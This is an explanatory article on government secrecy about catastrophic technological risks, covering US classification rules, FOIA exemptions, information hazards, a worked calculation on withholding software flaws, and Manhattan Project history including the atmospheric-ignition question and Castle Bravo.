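# Government secrecy in responses to catastrophic risks from new technology

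## How classification works and why governments apply it to new dangers

Government secrecy about catastrophic risk means withholding what a state knows about a danger that could kill or ruin very many people, or what it plans to do about it. The modern American practice dates from the Second World War and has since covered nuclear weapons, disease agents, flaws in computer systems and, most recently, artificial intelligence. The main instrument is classification, in which an authorised official marks information as harmful to national security if disclosed. Only people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work may then see it. Officials also withhold a great deal of information without classifying it, and different rules apply to that information.

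A case from December 2026 shows what the public learns when the details of a risk are withheld. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and two other US cybersecurity bodies announced that artificial intelligence companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the three bodies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. They did not describe the discoveries. A US official would not tell Wall Street Journal reporters which companies were involved, according to the Journal story carried in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA urged agencies to move to stronger encryption and to isolate and monitor any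 system they could not fix at once. That day, some officials and company staff knew what the problem was, while everyone else knew only that one existed. The day's reporting did not make clear whether anyone had formally classified the details.

### The rules of the American system

Presidents, rather than Congress, designed the classification system, and they still write nearly all its rules. Franklin D. Roosevelt issued the first presidential classification order in March 1940, relying on a 1938 law about the security of military installations and equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* finds no sign in that law's history that Congress expected this arrangement. A 1951 order made "national security" the ground for classifying and extended the power to non-military agencies. Congress has since passed some legislation on classification,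 such as the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* covers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026, names one large exception to presidential rulemaking. Nuclear weapons information, which lawyers call Restricted Data, is secret by statute from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

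*Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed on 29 December 2009, sets the current US classification rules. National Security Council staff set out to overhaul them in 2022, but the talks had produced no new policy by the end of 2024. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, supervises the classification system. In the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), its director, Michael Thomas, still described the 2009 order as the source of the rules.

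Under the order an official may classify something only when four conditions hold together:

1. The official has original classification authority, the power to decide that a piece of information becomes classified.
2. The government owns the information, controls it, produced it or had someone produce it.
3. The information falls into one of eight subject categories.
4. The official judges that one could reasonably expect unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

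The second condition matters for new technology because it means the order generally doesn't cover discoveries that a company or university makes with its own money. Besides the nuclear exception, there is one for patents, since the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on private applications. Government contractors and grantees who produce something they believe needs classifying must protect it and send it to an agency with the right authority, which then has 30 days to decide.

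Original classification authority belongs to the President, the Vice President and agency heads designated by the President, who may delegate it in writing to particular officials. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) reports 1,661 such delegations across 19 agencies: 694 for Top Secret, 963 for Secret and 4 for Confidential.

Most secrets do not come directly from the small group of officials with original classification authority. Anyone who copies or summarises classified material, or follows an agency's classification guide, marks the new document without needing that authority, a process called derivative classification. In 2017, the last year for which the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) published government-wide counts, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 for each original.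 ISOO then stopped publishing the figures because the agencies' data were so poor, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The first decision about a new danger is therefore unusually important, since thousands of people may apply it through a guide. ISOO inspected nine guides in fiscal year 2024 and found fault with eight. Three either lacked specific reasons for classification or left too much judgement to the reader.

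The three classification levels differ in how much harm to national security disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify information must not classify it, and one in doubt between two levels must choose the lower. Outsiders can do little to enforce either rule, because the doubt that counts is the official's own, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce the first rule in court.

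Three of the eight categories apply most directly to new technology: scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security; vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructures; and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. A method for making a virus deadlier could fall under the first and third, and a flaw in a power grid's software under the second. A fourth category, intelligence activities, includes cryptology. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not.

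Section 1.7 of the order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection. They also may not classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". The ban on improper motives is hard to enforce because the same document can be both embarrassing and dangerous. A report on an accident at a biodefence laboratory may reveal that its managers were careless and also how an enemy could get in. An official can cite the security risk honestly or as cover, and the marking will look the same. The research rule gives little protection in fields where basic work turns out to be useful for weapons, because that work can then be treated as clearly related to national security.

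The order rules out indefinite classification, so the official who classifies a record is supposed to set a date or event for its release. The default is ten years and the usual limit is 25. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically on 31 December of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. An agency head may exempt information that would, for example, help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, impair American cryptologic systems, or reveal current vulnerabilities of infrastructure. New technology is classified for much the same reasons, so records about catastrophic risk are the least likely to be released automatically. Further reviews follow at 50 and 75 years, and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret beyond 50 years. ISOO (2026) issued a new list of approved exemptions for all three stages on 3 August.

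Twenty-five years is a long time to wait for a warning. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body that Congress created, lists in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) two sets of records from the official inquiry into the 11 September 2001 attacks that were still classified: a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence the President had received on al-Qaeda, and seventeen interview transcripts. The inquiry had wanted both made public.

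### Health and science agencies after 2001

For most of the system's history the agencies that looked after disease, farming and pollution had no power to create secrets. That changed within months of the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed them. On 10 December 2001 George W. Bush signed the White House's *Designation Under Executive Order 12958* (2001), which let the Secretary of Health and Human Services classify information up to Secret. It is three sentences long and contains no reasons. The Secretary of Agriculture received the same power through the White House's *Designation Under Executive Order 12958* (2002), signed on 26 September. (Executive Order 12958 was the 1995 predecessor of the present rules.)

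On 6 May 2002, President George W. Bush gave the head of the Environmental Protection Agency the authority to classify information. Until then the agency had a policy of working openly, but it asked for the authority because its research into possible chemical, biological or radiological threats might produce findings relevant to national security, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Secrecy at the EPA*. The agency reportedly expected to use this power sparingly, partly because few of its employees had clearances, but its head could delegate that power to other senior officials.

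There is a sensible case for these designations, because they let the people who understood the science decide whether to classify it. Before them, a health official who came across something dangerous had to pass it to another department and wait. But the designations also allowed departments that ordinarily warn the public to classify those warnings. Obama renewed the Health Secretary's authority on the day he signed the present order.

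### Why "unclassified" does not mean "public"

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, lets anyone request records from federal agencies. It does not cover Congress, the courts, the President's closest advisers or a private company's own files. An agency must release the requested records it has unless one of nine exemptions applies, and four of these are relevant to technological dangers.

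Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Because the statute says "properly", information classified in violation of the order's own rules should not qualify. If the existence of a record is itself classified, section 3.6 of the White House order lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that it has the record, so the requester cannot tell whether the agency is withholding something or has nothing.

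Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, even if the information has not been classified. The nuclear secrecy law is one such statute. Others protect intelligence sources and methods, and details of critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give the government.

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency has obtained from outside. Lower courts had required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court made the exemption easier to invoke in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that information qualifies as confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private, at least where the government has promised privacy. A company that gives a federal tester the results of its safety experiments can often meet that standard, so the results may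 be withheld from the public even though nobody has judged that releasing them would threaten national security.

Exemption 5 covers memoranda within and between agencies that a court would not make the government hand over in a lawsuit. It is best known for protecting deliberation, meaning the drafts, options and advice that come before a decision. This protection does not normally cover purely factual material, and since 2016 it has lapsed once a record is 25 years old.

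There is also a formal system for sensitive information below the level of classification. Executive Order 13556 of 2010 created the label Controlled Unclassified Information for material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to safeguard. The label was meant to replace a patchwork of agency markings. ISOO reported that about half of the agencies it follows had completed a policy for it by the end of fiscal year 2024, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave the end of 2029 as its target date. The label is not by itself grounds for denying a FOIA request, but it does restrict who can handle a document and how widely it can be shared. A document that an official calls "unclassified" may therefore still be kept from the public.

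The United Kingdom has looser rules than the United States for marking records, but it regulates their release more. Its Cabinet Office has used three levels since 2014, Official, Secret and Top Secret. The lowest covers nearly all routine government work, so there is no separate unclassified category. Staff choose the level as they write, and original authority to classify is not limited to a short list of people. The marking does not decide what the public may see. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a department that withholds a record for national security reasons must usually also weigh the public interest in disclosure, although material from the intelligence services has absolute protection. An American agency that relies on Exemption 1 does not have to apply this test. However, the British Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for members of the security services to disclose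 anything about their work without authority, even if the disclosure causes no harm.

### Reasons for keeping a new danger secret

These rules determine what officials may hide, but they don't explain why officials would want to hide a new danger. Six reasons come up repeatedly. Each is a good reason under some condition, but the condition tends to get less attention than the reason.

The oldest reason to classify information is to deny a capability to others. For example, an executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to build a classified test of the hacking abilities of AI models. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the order but accepts that classifying the test stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. This reasoning works when the adversary lacks knowledge. It is weak against a rival state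 with good laboratories, which may be months from the same result, and against a small group that could read the instructions but has nobody with the skill to follow them.

When a state classifies information to protect sources and methods, it is hiding how it learned of a danger, and the adversary may already know about the danger. In July 2026, after Donald Trump had said that his appointee Bill Pulte could declassify "whatever" he wanted, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted a former official who said careless releases might ruin tools for breaking into foreign computers, harm relations with other governments and get people killed. These harms are serious, but they justify silence about a danger only when officials cannot separate the warning from its source, and frequently they can. The 2009 order directs them, where practicable, to move a small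 classified portion into an addendum so that the rest of a document can circulate.

A state may also want time to repair a weakness before attackers learn of it. For decades, software engineers have told the maker of a faulty product first and the public later, usually after an agreed number of days. The June 2026 order adopts a version of this practice. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes a clearinghouse under the Treasury that is to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. Secrecy is defensible here if a repair is possible, someone is working on it, and the people who must install it find out in time. Classification makes the last condition hard to meet. Hickok notes that many of the security professionals who protect critical infrastructure will not learn the results of the government's classified tests. A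 hospital technician without a clearance, for example, cannot act on a warning classified Secret.

Keeping an advantage over rivals resembles the first reason, but the aim is to stay ahead in a field that others are also entering. Secrecy serves this aim only if the state has a real lead and if secrecy slows the rival more than it slows the state's own researchers, who lose the chance to build on each other's work and catch each other's mistakes. Neither condition is easy to judge from inside a closed programme, where the people best able to recognise that the lead has gone may not have access to the evidence.

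Officials sometimes say, or later admit, that they kept quiet to avoid public alarm. This reason for secrecy has the weakest basis in American law. Fear of panic is not among the eight categories of classifiable information, and citing it comes close to withholding information to prevent embarrassment, which is forbidden. The argument could hold if people would respond to the news by hurting themselves or others and could do nothing useful to protect themselves. The COVID-19 pandemic provides evidence on whether people behave that way. The argument also leaves out the consequences if the news gets out anyway and the public learns that the government knew.

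Finally, secrecy can protect candid advice. Scientists may stop voicing tentative worries if they expect to see them in a newspaper, and those worries are useful in an emergency. This is the rationale for Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act. It supports keeping the discussion confidential, though less strongly once the decision is made, and it does not support withholding the facts under discussion.

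### Information hazards

Several of these reasons rest on the idea that true information can itself be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Lies and propaganda are a separate subject because the definition covers only true information.

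Bostrom sorts the hazards partly by how the information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that can do harm without details. For example, just knowing that a nuclear chain reaction could power a weapon gave physicists in several countries a starting point. An attention hazard arises when somebody points to one item among many that are already public. If an enemy has many possible weapons to choose from and cannot tell which would work, a government that visibly worries about one of them helps the enemy choose.

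Attention hazards are a particular problem for classification, because marking a subject secret, or refusing a request about it, can signal to observers that it is worth investigating. The logical remedy is to hide the secret's existence, but outsiders then have no chance to object. Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of open knowledge are so large and ignorance does harm of its own.

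Gregory Lewis and four co-authors applied the idea to the life sciences in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019). They note that biological security used to focus largely on materials, by locking up dangerous strains, recording who held them and inspecting freezers. As it becomes easier to build organisms from written instructions, the main concern becomes the instructions, which physical security cannot contain once they are published. Lewis and colleagues argue that existing controls suit this situation poorly and often begin too late, when the experiment is over and a manuscript is with an editor. They propose that scientists consider the hazard before they start, estimate how much the result would help well-meaning and ill-meaning people, and look for ways to disclose it that favour the well-meaning.

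In 2013, the discoverers of a supposedly new type of botulinum toxin published their finding but withheld the genetic sequence because they believed no known antitoxin worked against it. This made it hard for other laboratories to check the claim. When those laboratories were eventually able to study the toxin, they found that it was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin could neutralise it. Withholding the sequence was reasonable given what the discoverers believed, but it also delayed the discovery that they were wrong. A simple comparison of how much publication would help attackers and defenders can leave out this kind of harm.

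The proposal is also difficult to apply, because somebody has to estimate the benefit to each side, generally with little evidence about what people who mean harm already know. A government may have better evidence than a journal editor, but it also has its own interests, including using the hazard itself.

### A worked example: how long is a flaw worth hiding?

Suppose an agency finds a flaw in a widely used program. It can tell the maker, who will repair it, or it can keep the flaw secret for, say, a year and use it to spy on foreign governments.

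Let B be the value to the agency of a year's silence, p the chance that a hostile party finds the same flaw independently during that year, N the number of users exposed, and h the average loss per user if that happens. The net value of withholding is then

V = B − p × N × h

If B is $50 million and h is $20, then with 10 million users and a 5% chance of rediscovery, the expected loss is 0.05 × 10,000,000 × $20, or $10 million. Silence therefore has a net benefit of $40 million. The table gives V in millions of dollars for other combinations.

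| Chance of hostile rediscovery in the year | 1 million users | 10 million users | 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +49 | +40 | −50 |
| 20% | +46 | +10 | −350 |
| 50% | +40 | −50 | −950 |

Disclosure becomes the better choice when p, the chance of rediscovery, exceeds B ÷ (N × h). That threshold is 25% for 10 million users and 2.5% for 100 million. For 1 million users it is 250%, which no probability can reach, so the agency does better to keep quiet however likely rediscovery is.

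Real estimates of p vary considerably. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), studied a private stock of more than 200 undisclosed flaws and the means of exploiting them, and estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of such a stock within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, in *Taking Stock* (2017), studied over 4,300 flaws that researchers had reported, and estimated 15% to 20%. In the invented case with 10 million users, silence is clearly worthwhile at the lower estimate but only barely at the higher one. Both studies predate AI systems that can search for flaws at scale, which presumably raise p. Rediscoveries can also cluster in time. In 2014 a Google engineer and a Finnish company independently found the Heartbleed flaw at almost the same time, though it had been present for about two years in software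 that protected a large share of the world's websites.

The formula leaves out the risk that an adversary will steal knowledge of the flaw rather than discover it. It also treats a large loss as a multiple of a small one, which is doubtful when the loss could be a collapsed power grid. Nor does it account for the divided interests of the agency and the users, since the agency does the calculation and receives B while the users bear the expected loss. If secrecy is meant to allow time for a repair, most of its benefit is gone once the patch is out, but the cumulative chance of rediscovery keeps growing. A 20% chance each year becomes about 49% over three years.

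Outsiders can seldom check these figures. In the encryption case of December 2026, more than one company had reported discoveries. If two of them found the same weakness independently, p is high and there is little time for repair. As of 2 December, outsiders could not tell whether this had happened.

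## The Manhattan Project and the question of igniting the atmosphere

Government secrecy about nuclear weapons grew out of a private arrangement among physicists, who stopped publishing on the subject before any official told them to. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, then took over the research and kept it secret. A small group within the project had to judge whether a single bomb could ignite the whole atmosphere. Their answer was correct, but the later record of the same weapons programme gives less reason to trust secret review.

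### Szilard's ban on publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, worried about nuclear explosives years before anyone knew how to make one. The historian Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes a plan Szilard put to the head of physics at Oxford in 1935. Laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists were cool towards him. They thought, correctly, that his proposed way of releasing nuclear energy would not work.

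In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard about fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus when a neutron strikes it. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei and a chain reaction might follow. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the question quiet, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the possibility was real and taking precautions.

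By mid-March the Columbia physicists and a Paris team under Frédéric Joliot had separately found that fission does release neutrons. Szilard and his friends now had a more careful scheme. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that the submission date proved who was first, but the journals would delay printing while laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to accept the majority's decision. Leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion and thought that military experts would learn of any important result anyway.

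Joliot refused to join the plan. As far as he knew, it came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and a mistaken American press release made it look as if the key result was already public. He also feared that his team would lose credit and money if others published first. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's history of the bomb, gives another apparent reason, a letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. On either account, the plan required competing laboratories to trust each other, and one refusal was enough to end it. On 22 April 1939 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany responded by alerting their governments.

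Szilard had more success keeping research secret in 1940. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, then asked Fermi to hold back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This meant that carbon could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the figure secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, asked him to. Louis Turner at Princeton also delayed a paper predicting the fissionable element later named plutonium. In June the *Physical Review* nevertheless printed a paper on the first step towards making that element, by Berkeley researchers who had not seen the connection with fission.

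Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin obtained a committee at the National Research Council, an advisory body of scientists, and persuaded journal editors to send it every fission paper before printing. To reassure scientists worried about credit, he promised that their work would eventually appear with its original date. According to Weart, Breit had imposed complete censorship on American fission research within a few weeks, without any government participation. He needed the cooperation of only a few editors, whereas Szilard had needed that of every laboratory. The war also helped. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but German troops were now overrunning France.

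Fermi and Szilard were behind the ban, but in August 1940 an Army intelligence officer advised against employing either of them on secret work, according to The New York Review of Books. He thought Fermi was a Fascist and had heard that Szilard was pro-German.

Withholding the carbon figure probably did some good. German scientists made their own measurement later in 1940, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare heavy form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart says that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. The secrecy also hindered the British, who regarded carbon as an unlikely choice too.

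### Teller's worry and Compton's lake house

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, met a small group of theorists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and five others as participants. They discussed, among other things, a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make deuterium nuclei fuse. Teller asked whether the same heat might make the nitrogen in the air fuse.

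Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints in full a 1991 interview in which Bethe gave his version of what followed. Oppenheimer "got quite excited" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He thought that Teller was soon convinced, and that Oppenheimer was too once he returned.

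Compton drove Oppenheimer from the station to a holiday home on Otsego Lake in Michigan. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), drawing on Compton's memoir, reports that the two men concluded there that further experiments would be necessary to confirm that the air would not ignite. Nobody measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first bomb test, codenamed Trinity, on 16 July 1945, so the case for safety rested on theory.

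The people who assessed the danger were also designing the weapons. At the Berkeley meeting Konopinski suggested using tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, to make a fusion bomb easier to ignite, and he later carried out the main calculation on the atmosphere. No independent group had the job of looking for a mistake. That does not make his calculation wrong, and Teller, the keenest advocate of the hydrogen bomb, had raised the alarm. Even Compton seems not to have learned the answer. Bethe said that Compton saw neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's "much better" ones, and that Compton worried about the question for years.

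On the day of the Trinity test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, wrote afterwards that the length of the flash made him think for an instant that it had caught fire. Bethe said the thought never occurred to him. He was worried that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, would fail.

### What the ignition report compared

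The fullest calculation available to the public is in Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. The report is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but no copy is publicly known, so outsiders cannot check exactly what the scientists had worked out before the test.

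The physics is a race between heating and cooling. Nitrogen nuclei carry positive charge and repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide very fast, which requires an enormous temperature. Each fusion releases energy. If that energy made the neighbouring air hot enough to fuse as well, the reaction would spread. But in air that hot the electrons have come loose from their atoms, and as they swerve past nuclei they give off X-rays. Air is largely transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The authors compared the two rates in a safety factor:

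S = energy lost to radiation ÷ energy gained from fusion

If S stays above 1, the reaction dies out. The gain for each nitrogen nucleus per second is

½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre, Q is the energy released by one fusion, v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and σ is the cross-section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets mean an average over the speeds at a given temperature. The factor of ½ avoids counting each collision twice.

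Since nobody knew σ, the authors chose values that exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic case, they set it at the full geometric size of the nuclei, as though nuclei reacted every time they touched. They assumed that every reaction released 17.7 MeV, the yield of the most energetic outcome. (Physicists use the MeV, or million electronvolts, to measure the energy of single nuclei and also temperature.) At first, they also assumed that all of this energy stayed where it was released.

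Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air grew hotter, and S fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

The narrow margin of 1.6 applies to a temperature far beyond that of any bomb. Bethe (1946) put the air around an atomic bomb at roughly one million degrees. He calculated that even at 20 million degrees, his figure for the centre of an ordinary star, the air would radiate energy at least 10²⁶ times faster than the most likely reactions produced it. According to LA-602, heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV would require a bomb to fission about 1.5 million kilograms of material completely and put all the energy into the air. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. LA-602 also estimates that at most about 1% of a fission bomb's energy would go into heating the air in this way.

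The report also gives an argument that applies to much larger bombs. In a large enough volume of hot air, X-rays collide with electrons on the way out and carry off still more of the electrons' energy. This is a form of Compton scattering, the effect for which Arthur Compton won his Nobel Prize. Wiescher and Langanke read the report's abstract as leaving some danger open for bombs much more powerful than those of 1946. But according to the rest of the abstract, Compton scattering would make a chain reaction in air impossible even with those bombs.

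The body of the report is more cautious than its abstract. Its final page says only that it is "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread. The report allows a distant chance that "some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself. It adds that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres could still cause worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls for more work because the argument was complicated and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

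Experiments followed in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these fusion reactions. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who used it, said that for security reasons nobody told him and his colleagues directly why the data mattered. The measured cross-sections turned out smaller than LA-602 had assumed. The government declassified the report in 1979. That same year Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, worked out what it would take to ignite the oceans: twenty times as much deuterium as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.)

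The public seems to have gained little from the 33 years that LA-602 was kept secret, since Bethe had published the main argument in March 1946, five months before the report existed. He used prewar theory and the behaviour of stars, which any physicist could check. Time reported that he also told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that ignition seemed extremely unlikely. LA-602 may have stayed secret because it discusses the hydrogen bomb. In spring 1946, when the Navy was planning an underwater test, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in another branch of physics, warned Bethe about how scientists might appear to the public. If they looked careless, and people later learned that the case for safety was flimsy, people might turn against science altogether.

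### The "three in a million" threshold

Many accounts say that Compton set a numerical limit on the risk. The figure comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says Compton decided to proceed only if the chance of catastrophe was below three in one million. In Horgan's account of the same interview, Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. The first figure is nine times the second.

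The sourcing is poor in other ways. Buck wrote seventeen years after the lakeside conversation, and when the story resurfaced in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* says only that Compton "allegedly" gave her the odds. LA-602 contains no such probability and could not easily provide one, because a ratio of energy lost to energy gained does not measure the chance that the theory behind it is mistaken. If Bethe was right that Compton never saw the calculations, it is unclear what Compton would have compared with his limit.

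So there is no good evidence that anyone applied a threshold. That is arguably worse than a threshold of three in a million, because it means there is no sign that anyone decided what chance of ending human life was acceptable, or who had the authority to accept it.

### Who was kept out and who got in

Elected officials were not in a position to decide whether to accept the risk of igniting the atmosphere. The War Department told a handful of congressional leaders about the bomb in 1944 because it needed their help to secure funding, and most members voted for the money without knowing what it was for. Harry Truman, as a senator investigating war spending, asked about the project's factories in 1943 and dropped the matter when the Secretary of War asked him to. He learned little more as Vice President. His first full briefing came on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became President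 and less than three months before Trinity. There is no known record of anyone raising the ignition question with him, Franklin D. Roosevelt or Congress before the test.

Soviet intelligence did much better. It had reports of British work on a bomb by the autumn of 1941. From 1944 its sources at Los Alamos included Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist in Bethe's division, and Theodore Hall, a young physicist. When Truman told Joseph Stalin in July 1945 that America had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew what it was. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the design Fuchs had described.

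Breit's censorship created what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because the secrecy itself drew attention to fission research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped carrying papers on fission. He guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme.

If the carbon story is right, wartime secrecy worked against Germany, which had capable physicists but no well-placed source inside the project. The Soviet Union had such sources, and clearances did not protect against them, since Fuchs and Hall were both cleared.

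### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army released a detailed account of the bomb's development. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, had written it for General Leslie Groves, the project's military head. Smyth wanted citizens to have enough information to judge nuclear policy. Groves, more practically, wanted to set a clear limit on what the project's scientists could say. Thousands of them knew parts of the story, reporters would question them all, and without an official account each would have to guess what he could disclose. Groves's foreword warned that anyone who went beyond the report without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

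The project's rules for what Smyth could publish depended largely on how easily others could find it out. He could include what competent scientists already knew or could deduce from the fact that the bomb had worked, and what a small team in a college laboratory could discover within a year. The published text therefore explains fission, reactors, plutonium and the general methods of separating uranium. It leaves out implosion, the technique used in the Nagasaki bomb to squeeze a plutonium core with explosives, and the engineering that would have saved a rival years of trial and error.

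Readers could tell from a boundary of this kind where to start their own research. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes nine University of Pennsylvania scientists who had spent the war on radar and so had no legal duty to keep the bomb's secrets. In the autumn of 1945 they held seminars to work out the bomb's technical details. They started from the Smyth Report and, as Physics Today puts it, "extrapolated into dangerous territory", then prepared their notes for publication. Groves's rules could bind people who had agreed to them, but not an outsider with a good physics education. Congress addressed that gap in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the origin of the "born secret" rule.

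### Castle Bravo

Closed review had produced the right answer about the atmosphere, but it later produced a badly wrong estimate of the yield of Castle Bravo, a test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. This was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry. The caption to a reprint of Bethe's *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) gives the expected yield as six megatons and the actual yield as fifteen.

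The bomb's designers had misjudged the lithium in its fuel. They expected only the lighter isotope, lithium-6, to produce tritium for the fusion reaction, and treated lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, as nearly inert. But the very fast neutrons of the explosion also broke up lithium-7, producing extra tritium that made the explosion much larger.

The two calculations differed mostly in their treatment of unknowns. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not know how reactive nitrogen was, so they assumed the worst and checked whether their conclusion still held. The Bravo designers needed a best estimate of the yield, and theirs was wrong because they had left out a reaction. An outside nuclear physicist might have spotted the omission, but only if they knew the fuel's composition, which was secret. Nobody can show that open review would have caught it. Still, the success of the ignition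 calculation is weak evidence for secret review in general, because a method that assumes the worst about unknowns can give the right answer even without outside review.

The explosion threw up pulverised coral, which fell as radioactive ash on inhabited atolls to the east. American ships evacuated the people of Rongelap about two days later. The ash also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. One of the crew died that September.

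On 11 March the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the weapons programme, announced that 28 Americans and 236 islanders had received some radiation during a "routine" test. It said there were no burns and all were well. Skin burns and hair loss soon appeared among the people of Rongelap. The fishing boat reached port on 14 March, and after that the commission could no longer control the story. By 7 April the *New York Herald Tribune* had reported a yield of about fourteen megatons, compared with the four to six expected. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an account based on the press of the time, repeats these figures. American officials still declined to tell Japanese doctors what the ash contained, because its composition could reveal how the bomb worked.

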